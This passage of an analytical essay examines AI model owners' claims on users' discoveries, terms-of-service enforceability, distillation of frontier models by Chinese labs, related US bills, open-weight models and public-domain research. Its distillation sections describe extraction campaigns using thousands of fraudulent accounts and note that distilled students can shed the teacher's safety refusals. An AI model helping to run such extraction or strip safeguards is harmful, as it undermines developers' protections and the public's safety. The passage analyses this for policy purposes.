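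Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, compared the proposal to giving Stephen King free word-processing software for a share of his next book. Albergotti argued that trials are the bottleneck in medicine, and that drugs designed with AI do better in early safety trials but are no more likely to win approval. The point about trials is a good reason to expect a low royalty. The word processor comparison is less convincing, because an AI model may design the molecule, which is more like suggesting the book's plot.

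Drug companies already pay AI companies by results when those companies do much of the discovery work. In January 2024, Isomorphic Labs agreed to look for drugs for Eli Lilly for $45 million upfront, up to $1.7 billion for meeting agreed milestones, and royalties on sales. OpenAI's proposal was new in that the owner of a general-purpose model might ask for such a share.

No royalty deal of that kind seems to have followed by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, contain no claim to a share of users' discoveries. Jensen's *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (2026) reported that the drugmaker Novo Nordisk chose Anthropic's Claude Science in September, but that was an agreement to use Anthropic's models, and there is no sign that Anthropic gets a royalty. In October, pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development*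 reported a $1.5 billion partnership between AstraZeneca and the AI drug company insitro. Such totals usually include payments that depend on success, but insitro is a specialist drug developer, so the deal is closer to Isomorphic's.

OpenAI has an indirect stake in some discoveries through its investment in Chai Discovery, which began in OpenAI's offices and was worth $3.8 billion in July 2026. Chai licenses antibody-design models and has no drugs of its own, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026). It signed deals with six drug companies in nine months. The industry had long believed that selling software to drug companies was a small business and that most of the money was in owning part of each drug. Chai's co-founder Joshua Meier thinks AI has become valuable enough to change that.

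One of the six, GSK, tested the model before signing. GSK chose the biological targets, Chai supplied designs, and GSK's own laboratory found at least one working design for each target. Such a trial partly solves Arrow's problem that buyers can't judge information without seeing it, because GSK could judge the model from a few designs and then pay for access to the rest. It also makes a royalty less necessary, since a buyer that knows the tool works has less need for the seller to share the risk.

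### Reach-through royalties in biotechnology

The kind of royalty Friar and Altman described is called a reach-through royalty, in which the supplier of a research tool takes a share of the sales of whatever the tool helped discover. Biologists fought over such royalties in the 1990s.

Two Harvard researchers, Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart, engineered the OncoMouse, a mouse that readily developed cancer. In 1988 it became the first animal patented in the US. The chemical company DuPont had funded the work and held an exclusive licence to the patent. DuPont restricted how scientists could share the mice, asked them for reports on their research, and wanted a share of sales from any product they discovered with the mice.

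DuPont also owned Cre-lox, a method for removing a gene from only one tissue of a mouse. An enzyme called Cre cuts the DNA at short marker sequences called lox sites, which researchers place on either side of the gene. Scientists could then study the gene's role in the brain, for example, even if mice that lacked it everywhere died before birth. DuPont offered Cre-lox on similar terms, and many scientists and universities objected.

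The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's academic biology, reached agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox in 1998 and on OncoMice in 1999. These let academic researchers use the technologies for non-commercial work and share their mice with one another without promising DuPont anything from later products. Companies still needed a commercial licence. The NIH also issued guidelines in December 1999 that discouraged the researchers it funded from imposing reach-through terms on each other.

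*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion, Dewatripont, Kolev and Stern, 2016) estimated the agreements' effects by linking each type of mouse to the paper that first described it and counting that paper's citations each year. It then compared the change in citations for mice covered by the agreements with the change for other laboratory mice. For example, if annual citations rose from 10 to 15 for the covered mice and from 10 to 12.5 for the others, the estimated effect would be 20%, because 15 is 20% more than 12.5.

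The real increase was also roughly a fifth. Much of it came from scientists and institutions that hadn't used the particular mouse before, and the research covered a wider range of topics. A tool owner may not notice when its terms prevent such research. DuPont could see which laboratories refused its terms, but not which lines of research nobody had started.

The study is good evidence that the old terms held back academic research, but it can't show how much of the harm came from the royalty, because the agreements also relaxed the limits on sharing. A scientist may care more about getting a mouse from a colleague next week than about a royalty on a drug 15 years later. Citations also don't measure the value of discoveries. The study doesn't show whether companies would develop fewer tools if they expected to earn less from them.

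Unlike a mouse, an AI model doesn't need to be shared among users, because its owner can supply millions of them directly. But the owner could again demand reports, because to collect a royalty on discoveries, it needs to know what its customers discovered and how much they sold. If one company had such agreements in every industry, it would learn which lines of research were succeeding before its competitors did.

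### A fee or a royalty

Suppose a project is expected to bring in sales of 100 and cost 92, not counting the fee for the AI model. If the model owner charges a fixed fee of 5, the project makes a profit of 3 and goes ahead. If the owner instead charges a royalty of 10% of sales, the project would lose 2, so the company abandons it, the model owner gets nothing, and the public doesn't get the product.

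A royalty on sales ignores costs, so even a 10% rate takes more than the entire profit of 8 here. A 5% royalty would leave the project with the same profit as the fee does. The model owner might avoid the problem by charging 10% of profits instead, which would be only 0.8, but the customer would then have a reason to exaggerate its costs.

As in a patent thicket, several modest royalties can also add up to a prohibitive total. If the owners of an AI model, a database and a laboratory robot each ask for 3% of sales, a project that would otherwise make a profit of 8% of sales loses 1% instead. Heller and Eisenberg (1998) warned of this problem in *Can Patents Deter Innovation?*, an article on biomedical research.

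Heller and Eisenberg also recognised that royalties let researchers with little money use a tool immediately and pay only if they discover something valuable. The table compares the first project with a smaller one that has a wider margin.

| Project | Sales | Other costs | Profit with a fee of 5 | Profit with a 10% royalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with a thin margin | 100 | 92 | 3 | −2 |
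| Small, with a wide margin | 10 | 6 | −1 | 3 |

The smaller project, which might be a treatment for a rare disease, would go ahead only under the royalty. A model owner could serve both projects by letting customers choose between the fee and the royalty.

Royalties also share risk. The expected sales of 100 might be a one-in-ten chance of selling 1,000 and a nine-in-ten chance of selling nothing. With a fixed fee, the customer pays 5 whether or not the project succeeds. With a 5% royalty, it pays 50 if the project succeeds, when it can afford to, and nothing if it fails. The average payment is 5 either way. A large drug company with 50 projects may not care about the difference, but a fixed fee might bankrupt a start-up with one project before it could try again.

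A model owner that depends on royalties also has a reason to provide better tools for the customer's problem or run a longer search, because it would earn nothing from a useless answer. This argument is strongest for Altman's version, in which OpenAI pays for the computing. If the customer pays the usual price plus a royalty, the model owner takes less of the risk.

### How far the terms bind

Courts would probably enforce a royalty that a drug company had negotiated and signed. They are less likely to enforce some of the restrictions that ordinary users accept by opening an account. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley (2024) found in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that AI companies hadn't tried to enforce these terms against users, apart from suspending accounts, although people broke them constantly.

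A software company that licenses its program can usually sue for copyright infringement if a customer breaks the licence. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies mostly can't do this, because neither model weights nor model outputs are likely to qualify for copyright. No human writes the weights, and the lack of a human author is a similar problem for the outputs. The companies have also given away any rights they had in the outputs, so they have to rely on the user's promise to follow the terms of service.

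A user's promise in the terms of service may be unenforceable in the United States, where federal copyright law overrides some state contract law. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced terms that forbade commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, even though copyright didn't protect the listings. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a different appeals court refused to let a website use its terms to stop Google from copying song lyrics, because the terms would have created much the same right as copyright. Courts could therefore either enforce or reject a ban on reusing AI outputs. A promise to pay royalties is easier to defend, since copyright law doesn't give anyone a right to a share of the sales of a product such as a battery.

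Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less likely to enforce the bans on competing models than the bans on harmful uses. California law, which governs OpenAI's terms for individuals, limits restrictions between businesses less strictly than non-compete agreements with employees. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), a case about a drug collaboration, the state's Supreme Court said that judges should ask whether such a restriction promotes competition more than it suppresses it. Under that test, a ban that protects a small developer from being copied would be more likely to be upheld than one that lets a dominant developer keep customers from entering its market.

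A contract binds only its parties, so a ban on reusing outputs also weakens once the outputs are public. If a chemist publishes a model's analysis of an electrolyte, a reader who never accepted the terms can generally use the analysis for anything, including training a model.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid than let companies decide through their terms of service. They accept that this leaves developers with fewer ways to stop misuse. But terms that a court might not enforce can still affect what users do. A university's lawyers may tell its researchers to obey them, and an AI company can close a customer's account without going to court. A laboratory that has built its work around one model could lose weeks of research if its account were closed, so it has a strong reason to comply.

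### When competition would remove the terms

DuPont could ask for reach-through royalties because it controlled the patents and researchers had no good substitute for its technologies. A model owner's bargaining power depends on how much better its model is than the best alternative.

The project in the earlier example has costs of 92. If the leading model would produce sales of 100, and a rival's would produce 97 for a fee of 1, the customer would make a profit of 4 with the rival's model. The leader can therefore charge at most 4, or a royalty of 4%. If the rival's model would produce sales of only 90, the customer would lose money using it, so the leader could take almost the entire profit of 8. The owner of a model that produces only about 11% more sales can therefore capture nearly all the profit from a project with a thin margin.

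In late 2026, AI companies seem to be competing closely enough to prevent large royalties on most research. Strict terms can also give others a reason to build a replacement, as they did with AlphaFold 3. In November 2024, about six months after Google DeepMind announced that model, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which was nearly as accurate and free for commercial use. But if one company pulled far ahead in AI research, royalties could become common and would give it more money to reinvest.

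The companies could also limit competition by reserving their best models for partners who agree to share their discoveries. A battery maker could still rent last year's model for a fixed fee, but it would compete against a rival with a better one. The companies could do this without changing the terms that ordinary users accept.

Competition has done less to remove the bans on building rival models. Most customers want to do things like make batteries or write software, so few would pay more for the right to train a general-purpose AI. Those who care most about the bans are potential competitors, whom the leading companies least want to help. Developers of open-weight models have different incentives, because they benefit when others build on their work. In July 2024, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama outputs to improve other models, and DeepSeek expressly allowed distillation when it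 released R1 six months later.

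## Copying a model: distillation and open weights

The bans on building rival models protect a model's ability to make discoveries, which is more valuable than any single discovery. The model that found the electrolyte can also be used to look for a catalyst, an antibiotic or a better way to train its own successor. A company that acquired the model's abilities could make such discoveries itself instead of copying them one at a time.

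It could acquire all of them by stealing the weights, or some of them by distillation, or it could simply download an open-weight model.

### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and collects the answers. The developer then adjusts the parameters of a weaker model, the student, until the student tends to answer the same way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* explains that a developer who has the teacher's parameters can also match the student's inner workings to the teacher's. AI companies can do this with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, but a rival usually sees only the teacher's answers.

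A student model can learn more from answers that include the reasoning than from answers alone. If the teacher model's answer explains why one salt lowers the freezing point of an electrolyte, the student may learn to reason about other salts. The student's developer can also target particular skills by choosing which questions to ask the teacher, according to CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank.

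DeepSeek measured the effect on its own models in its January 2025 paper on R1. It trained a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error instead, it solved only 47%. So distillation can transfer most of a narrow skill, at least when the same company owns both models.

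The student learns much less about subjects that the questions didn't cover. The rival also doesn't get the teacher's training methods, data or chips, which it would need to build the next model. In an April 2026 memorandum reported by Asia Times, the White House said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The White House added that these models can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

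### Why existing law fits badly

Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers a model's answers or its weights. A company whose weights leaked might therefore be unable to use copyright against strangers who downloaded them. Karim (2026) adds in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that distillation copies a model's behavior rather than its code or text, and copyright doesn't cover methods of operation. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), an appeals court let a company copy the menu commands of a competitor's spreadsheet because they were the means of operating the program.

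Trade secret law protects weights well while they stay on the company's servers. But if a thief posts them publicly, they stop being secret, and the company may have no legal claim against people who find them later.

A model's answers are harder to protect because the company sells them to customers, and the law allows reverse engineering. The company would have to argue that its rival collected the answers by improper means. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) offers some support for that argument. Anyone could get a life insurance quote from Compulife's website, but the defendants used a program to collect tens of millions of them. An appeals court held that this could be improper even though no single quote was secret. Using fraudulent accounts to ask a model millions of questions looks fairly similar, but Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes the law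 on distillation as unsettled.

Contract law seems to fit best, since the leading companies' terms forbid customers to train competing models. But a laboratory that buys a model's answers through a reseller may never have accepted the terms, and one in China may be able to ignore an American judgment. A court would also have to decide how much of the rival's income came from those answers rather than from everything else that went into its model.

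The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer hadn't violated the Act when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use, because the Act doesn't cover people who misuse information they are entitled to obtain. By that reasoning, a paying customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers breaks the terms of service without violating the Act. The Act is more likely to apply to someone who returns under a false name after a ban. According to 商傳媒, the White House concluded that neither this law nor the Defend Trade Secrets Act can deal with large-scale distillation.

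### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. In it, the company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

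If the average answer were 2,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would come to 32 billion tokens. At the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6, they would cost $800,000, a tiny fraction of what a leading model costs to train.

In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its open-weight Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency linked six Chinese companies to distillation campaigns: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably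 aware of the campaigns (Defense One, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

China rejects the charge. Its embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China threatened "countermeasures" in September if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

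### How much distillation contributed

The public evidence that Chinese companies collected many answers is fairly good, although it comes mainly from Anthropic and the American government, which both have an interest in the matter. The evidence that those answers account for the quality of Chinese models is much weaker.

Anthropic said that the companies' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gave no measurement. The three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. That claim is about strategy, and the companies could have relied heavily on distillation without gaining much from it. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a campaign improves a model. They would need to compare the model with a version trained the same way without the copied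 answers, and only the developer could make that version.

If the accusation about Kimi K3 is true, Fable probably contributed only to the last stages of K3's training. Anthropic released Fable to the public on June 9, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), and Kimi K3 was out by July 21, so Moonshot had about six weeks at most to learn from Fable. Developers usually train large models for months. The last stages can matter a lot, as DeepSeek's experiment suggests, but Moonshot would still have built most of the model some other way.

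Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, accepts that distillation helped Chinese laboratories start building reasoning models. But he attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in how the company used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and says Moonshot independently developed its methods for running many agents together. He expects a crackdown to slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

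The best test so far of whether distillation saves developers time came when American companies improved their defences against it. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This suggests that distillation was saving Z.AI time, but it is one anonymous account of one delay with several causes. In the same week, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it said performed as well as models about three or four times its size.

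### Two bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) would give the government new ways to punish foreign distillers. As introduced in April, it would have the State Department publish a list of "model extraction attackers." The Commerce Department and other agencies would then decide whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The president could also freeze attackers' assets in the United States.

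The bill's definition of an attack would cover both using fraudulent accounts to train another model and simply breaking terms of service that forbid such training. Any foreign person who does either is an "entity of concern", wherever they live. A German university group that paid for Claude honestly but broke the terms by training a small chemistry model on its answers could therefore end up on the same list as a company that used thousands of false accounts.

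商傳媒 reports the objection that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. A model owner could therefore widen the reach of federal sanctions by changing its terms. Critics want the bill to apply only to cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want it to protect open-source development and safety research, and to make the government publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation.

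The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on April 22 (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) by a vote of 43 to 0 (The Lobby, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that it would cost about $35 million through 2031. There is no sign that the full House has voted on it. On November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

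The AI Cyber Defense Act, proposed in October by one Republican and one Democrat, is much milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models develop. Voluntary standards would help companies defend themselves without making breaches of their contract terms subject to federal sanctions.

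### The case for stronger protection

Companies need a period of exclusivity to recover the cost of training. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $150 million a month, after running costs, until a rival offers something equally good for almost nothing. With a nine-month lead, the company earns $1.35 billion, a profit of $350 million. If distillation cuts the lead to four months, it earns $600 million and would have done better not to train the model.

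Republican congressman Pat Harrigan, who sponsored the October bill, told Johnson that China can stay six to 12 months behind for 5% to 10% of the spending. He fears that China will speed up and overtake once the American market falters. This second claim is less convincing than the first, because a company that depends on copying would have to do the expensive research it had been avoiding to overtake the leader.

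There is also little sign yet that distillation has discouraged investment. The agencies date the Chinese campaigns to 2024, and American companies have increased their spending enormously since then. They might have spent more without the copying, but there is no obvious shortage of money for training in 2026.

Distillation also raises a safety concern, whatever its effect on profits. A company can train its model to refuse to help with biological weapons and add filters that block dangerous requests. A student model doesn't inherit the filters, and it inherits the refusals only if the distiller includes them in the training data. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that people could copy a model's core abilities without its safety measures. If the distiller then publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. The concern is serious, but it applies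 to any capable open-weight model without good safeguards, whether or not it was distilled.

Anthropic also argues that distillation weakens American chip export controls, which are meant to slow China's AI development. A Chinese laboratory can partly make up for having fewer chips by distilling models that Americans trained on more of them. It could then supply the results to the Chinese military or surveillance services. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so the controls limit copying too.

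*AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends targeted measures: using the Entity List, considering sanctions under a 2022 law on the theft of American intellectual property, and developing minimum standards of defence for the wider industry.

### The case against

American AI companies trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without permission. They defend this as fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law that allows some unlicensed copying, particularly when it serves a new purpose and doesn't harm the market for the original.

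On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department supported OpenAI against The New York Times and other publishers, calling OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative". About a week later, the three security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that the government can't consistently hold both positions. *The Fair Use Paradox* (Willems, 2025) contends that the more persuasively AI companies argue for fair use, the more they weaken their own case against distillation.

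On copyright alone, a company that trains a model on Claude's answers would have a better case than one that trains on newspaper articles. It probably copies nothing that copyright protects, so it wouldn't need a defence. Copyright does protect newspaper articles, so a company that copies them for training needs fair use as a defence.

The American companies can reply that they object to fraud and broken promises, not to learning. A 2025 ruling against one of them, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, supports a similar distinction. The judge held that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. On the same principle, a rival could train on answers it bought honestly but not on answers it obtained with false accounts. Fedasiuk favours a similar rule, with sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation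 itself. This seems the most consistent position. H.R. 8283 goes further by treating a breach of the terms as sufficient grounds for sanctions.

The more important objection for the concentration of power is that distillation helps weaker companies catch up. In the earlier model of a technological lead, suppose, again with invented numbers, that reinvestment increases the lead by 20% a year and diffusion then reduces it by 20%. The lead is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 each year, so it shrinks by 4% a year. If measures against distillation cut the loss to 15%, the factor becomes 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, and the lead grows by 2% a year.

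Distillation has also helped at least one American company compete with the leaders. Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and called it standard practice, according to Mondaq. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused in February of the largest of the three campaigns, makes one of the cheap models that limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. Fedasiuk argues that if no developer could use distillation, the main beneficiaries would be two or three leading laboratories.

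Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that lawmakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. If it contributes little, tighter rules would do little to protect national security or help developers recover their investment, and could still burden honest researchers. If it contributes a lot, tighter rules would protect more investment but also remove more competition.

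### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models let people use advanced AI without a model owner's permission. A battery maker, for example, can run one on its own computers, so its recipe doesn't end up in another company's logs. No company can close its account or demand a royalty on the battery maker's discoveries.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The second figure is probably the better guide to the open-weight lag now that the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Harrigan's range of six to 12 months is more recent, but it is a politician's estimate of the American lead over other countries, not a measurement of open-weight models.

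Epoch AI's figures compare models that the public can use, so they understate the lag behind the models that leading companies use for their own research. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it seven months after the release, the company has had a ten-month head start. The lag could grow if developers stop publishing their weights. Developers publish weights by choice, often to win users, and one that caught up with the leaders might prefer to charge for access.

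### Weights without compute

Anyone can download published weights, but running a large model takes expensive hardware. Z.AI's planned GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, which take up 3,000 gigabytes at one byte each. One of Nvidia's B300 chips has 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take at least 11 chips, and in practice probably two servers with eight chips each. The Business Times put the cost of renting a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November. Renting 16 would cost about $115 an hour, or $1 million a year.

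A battery manufacturer could easily afford that. If the two servers could run 100 AI agents at once, a weekend's search for an electrolyte would cost about $5,500. For a user with a single problem, a good open-weight model may be nearly as useful as the best closed one.

A laboratory trying to match the leaders in AI research would need far more than two servers. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents active on its main research platform in August. At 100 agents for every two servers, running that many would take 4,800 chips and cost about $300 million a year, before paying for any experiments. A university with two servers could have the same weights but do only one three-hundredth as much work. Smaller models reduce the cost for everyone. GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, would fit on a single server, and could replace a larger model if it is as good as Z.AI says. But the company with the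 most chips could then run more agents too.

Moonshot knows how it trained its models and publishes their weights, but it still depends on computing power rented abroad, which a US rule has restricted since November 19. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses that computing power altogether.

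## Discoveries in the public domain

Publishing a discovery, like publishing a model's weights, doesn't guarantee that many people can use it. A discovery is unowned if nobody has a legal right to stop others from using it independently. It is published if anyone can look it up, and usable if an outsider with ordinary means can benefit from it.

A discovery that nobody owns can still be secret. If an AI company finds a faster algorithm that is too abstract to patent and keeps it on a private server, rivals are free to use the algorithm but must first work it out themselves. Even a published discovery may be of little use to people without enough computing power. Anyone can read a paper on a better way to train AI models, but a university with 16 chips gains little from a method that helps only those with 100,000. By contrast, any student with a laptop can run a published algorithm for finding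 a minimum spanning tree.

Changes to patent law mostly affect whether a discovery is owned. Two studies of human genes suggest that access can matter more.

### Celera's genes

The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post DNA sequences online within 24 hours of reading them. Celera, a private company founded in 1998, set out to finish first. In 2001 it released a draft that included genes the public project hadn't reached. The public project sequenced those genes itself over the next two years, so they were all in the public domain by 2003.

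Until then, Celera controlled them by contract. Anyone could view the data after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for fuller access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. The companies knew the data would soon be free, but according to Celera's founder, Craig Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it".

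In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams compared 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced first with 2,851 others that became public in 2001. The table gives the results up to 2009.

| Outcome | Celera's genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Some evidence of a link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Strong evidence of a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
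| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps exaggerate Celera's effect, because the public project had targeted medically important genes early and left Celera with less promising ones. After adjusting for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, Heidi Williams estimated a reduction of roughly 20% to 30% in later research and products. Her estimates for individual outcomes range from about 12% for papers to 35% for evidence of a link.

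She also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research gave no sign that it had released the better ones first. Scientists soon published about as often on both groups, but they still knew less about the second. The results are consistent with one extra year of Celera's control causing a permanent loss of one year of research.

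Celera may still have done more good than harm. The public project had planned to finish in 2005 and moved its target to 2003 after Celera appeared. Celera's restrictions covered only about 6% of known genes, so getting the whole genome two years sooner could easily have been worth more than the research the restrictions prevented. Some scientists may also have switched to other genes instead of doing less research. Heidi Williams concludes only that, once Celera had entered the race, paying it a lump sum to release its data might have been better than letting it sell access.

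Celera's restrictions came from a contract, so refusing patents on genes wouldn't have removed them. The contract let academics use the data for non-commercial research, but one scientist told Heidi Williams she wasn't sure she could share the data with her own graduate students. A company that wanted a licence had to describe its planned product to Celera, which was also developing genetic products and could have copied the idea. A drug company negotiating a royalty with a model owner that also designs drugs would face the same risk.

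### Why gene patents had less effect

Heidi Williams later studied gene patents with Bhaven Sampat and got a very different result. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on follow-on innovation. They linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so a simple comparison with unpatented genes would have been misleading. One of their solutions was to use the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so luck partly determines which of two similar applications succeeds.

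The two results are compatible because the studies examined different restrictions. Scientists could read the sequences in both successful and unsuccessful patent applications without signing anything, so the patent study measured the effect of a legal right on knowledge that was already public. Celera restricted access to the data itself. Academics also often ignore patents, and owners seldom sue them, whereas nobody could get Celera's data without accepting its terms.

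Some gene patents could have been harmful even though the average effect was zero. Myriad Genetics enforced its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer against laboratories that offered tests for them, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that naturally occurring DNA can't be patented. Other patents may also have covered the genes in the unsuccessful applications, or researchers may have avoided those genes while the applications were pending. The study therefore can't show what would have happened if nobody had been able to patent genes. But together with the Celera study, it suggests that people worried about follow-on research into AI's discoveries should pay at least as much attention to contracts and withheld data as to patents.

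### OpenAI's mathematics

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an internal model. The papers cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. One paper proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said that a human who had done this would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", according to *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (The Straits Times, 2026).

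Everyone can use the theorems, which nobody can own. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI also released complete proofs in Lean, so readers don't have to trust the company. The other proofs take more work to use because a mathematician has to check them first. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics.

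OpenAI kept the model private and released prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it said it was working to release the model responsibly, but gave no date. It also said that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its more expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. A large university could afford that, but it couldn't buy access to the model.

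OpenAI therefore gave up very little money by releasing the proofs. It couldn't have patented the theorems, and few of them would have made money as secrets. As we would expect from Teece's argument about complementary assets, OpenAI gave away something it couldn't sell and kept the scarce asset that produced it. The proofs also advertise the model. The release was still a gift, since OpenAI could have published nothing, but it is poor evidence that AI companies will be as generous with discoveries worth money.

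Some mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had obtained the results. OpenAI had recently helped set up an independent advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI followed the group's advice on publication but rejected its request that AI developers "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models". OpenAI replied that it needed such tests to develop better tools for scientists. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research.

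According to TechSpot, some mathematicians also doubt that they can build on the results without the model. This seems too pessimistic about the theorems themselves, because a mathematician can use a complete proof without knowing how its author thought of it. The concern is stronger for follow-up research. If a new theorem suggests 50 further questions, OpenAI can put all 50 to its model that evening, while a graduate student might spend three years on one and then find that OpenAI has published the answer.

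OpenAI has since acknowledged that publishing a proof doesn't make people understand it. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which accompanied another release on October 26, describes the new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups that would try to understand them, so much of the work of making the results usable falls to people who didn't produce them.

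### Is AI enclosing the scientific commons?

Between about 1600 and 1800, English landowners enclosed, or fenced off, land where villagers had held rights to graze animals and gather firewood. The astronomer Peter Williams (2026) argues in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that AI makes a similar enclosure of science possible. His argument has four main premises.

1. The scientific literature is a commons, which nobody owns as a whole and everybody shares. Researchers build it without taking orders from a company or responding to prices, and they use peer review to keep out bad work.
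2. AI models owe most of their value to this and other shared writing. He cites a study which found that training text would be the largest cost of building a model if developers had to pay for the labour of writing it.
3. AI companies turn this shared wealth into private profit and give back very little. They hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, while writers have received a few billion at most, mainly from Anthropic's settlement over pirated books.
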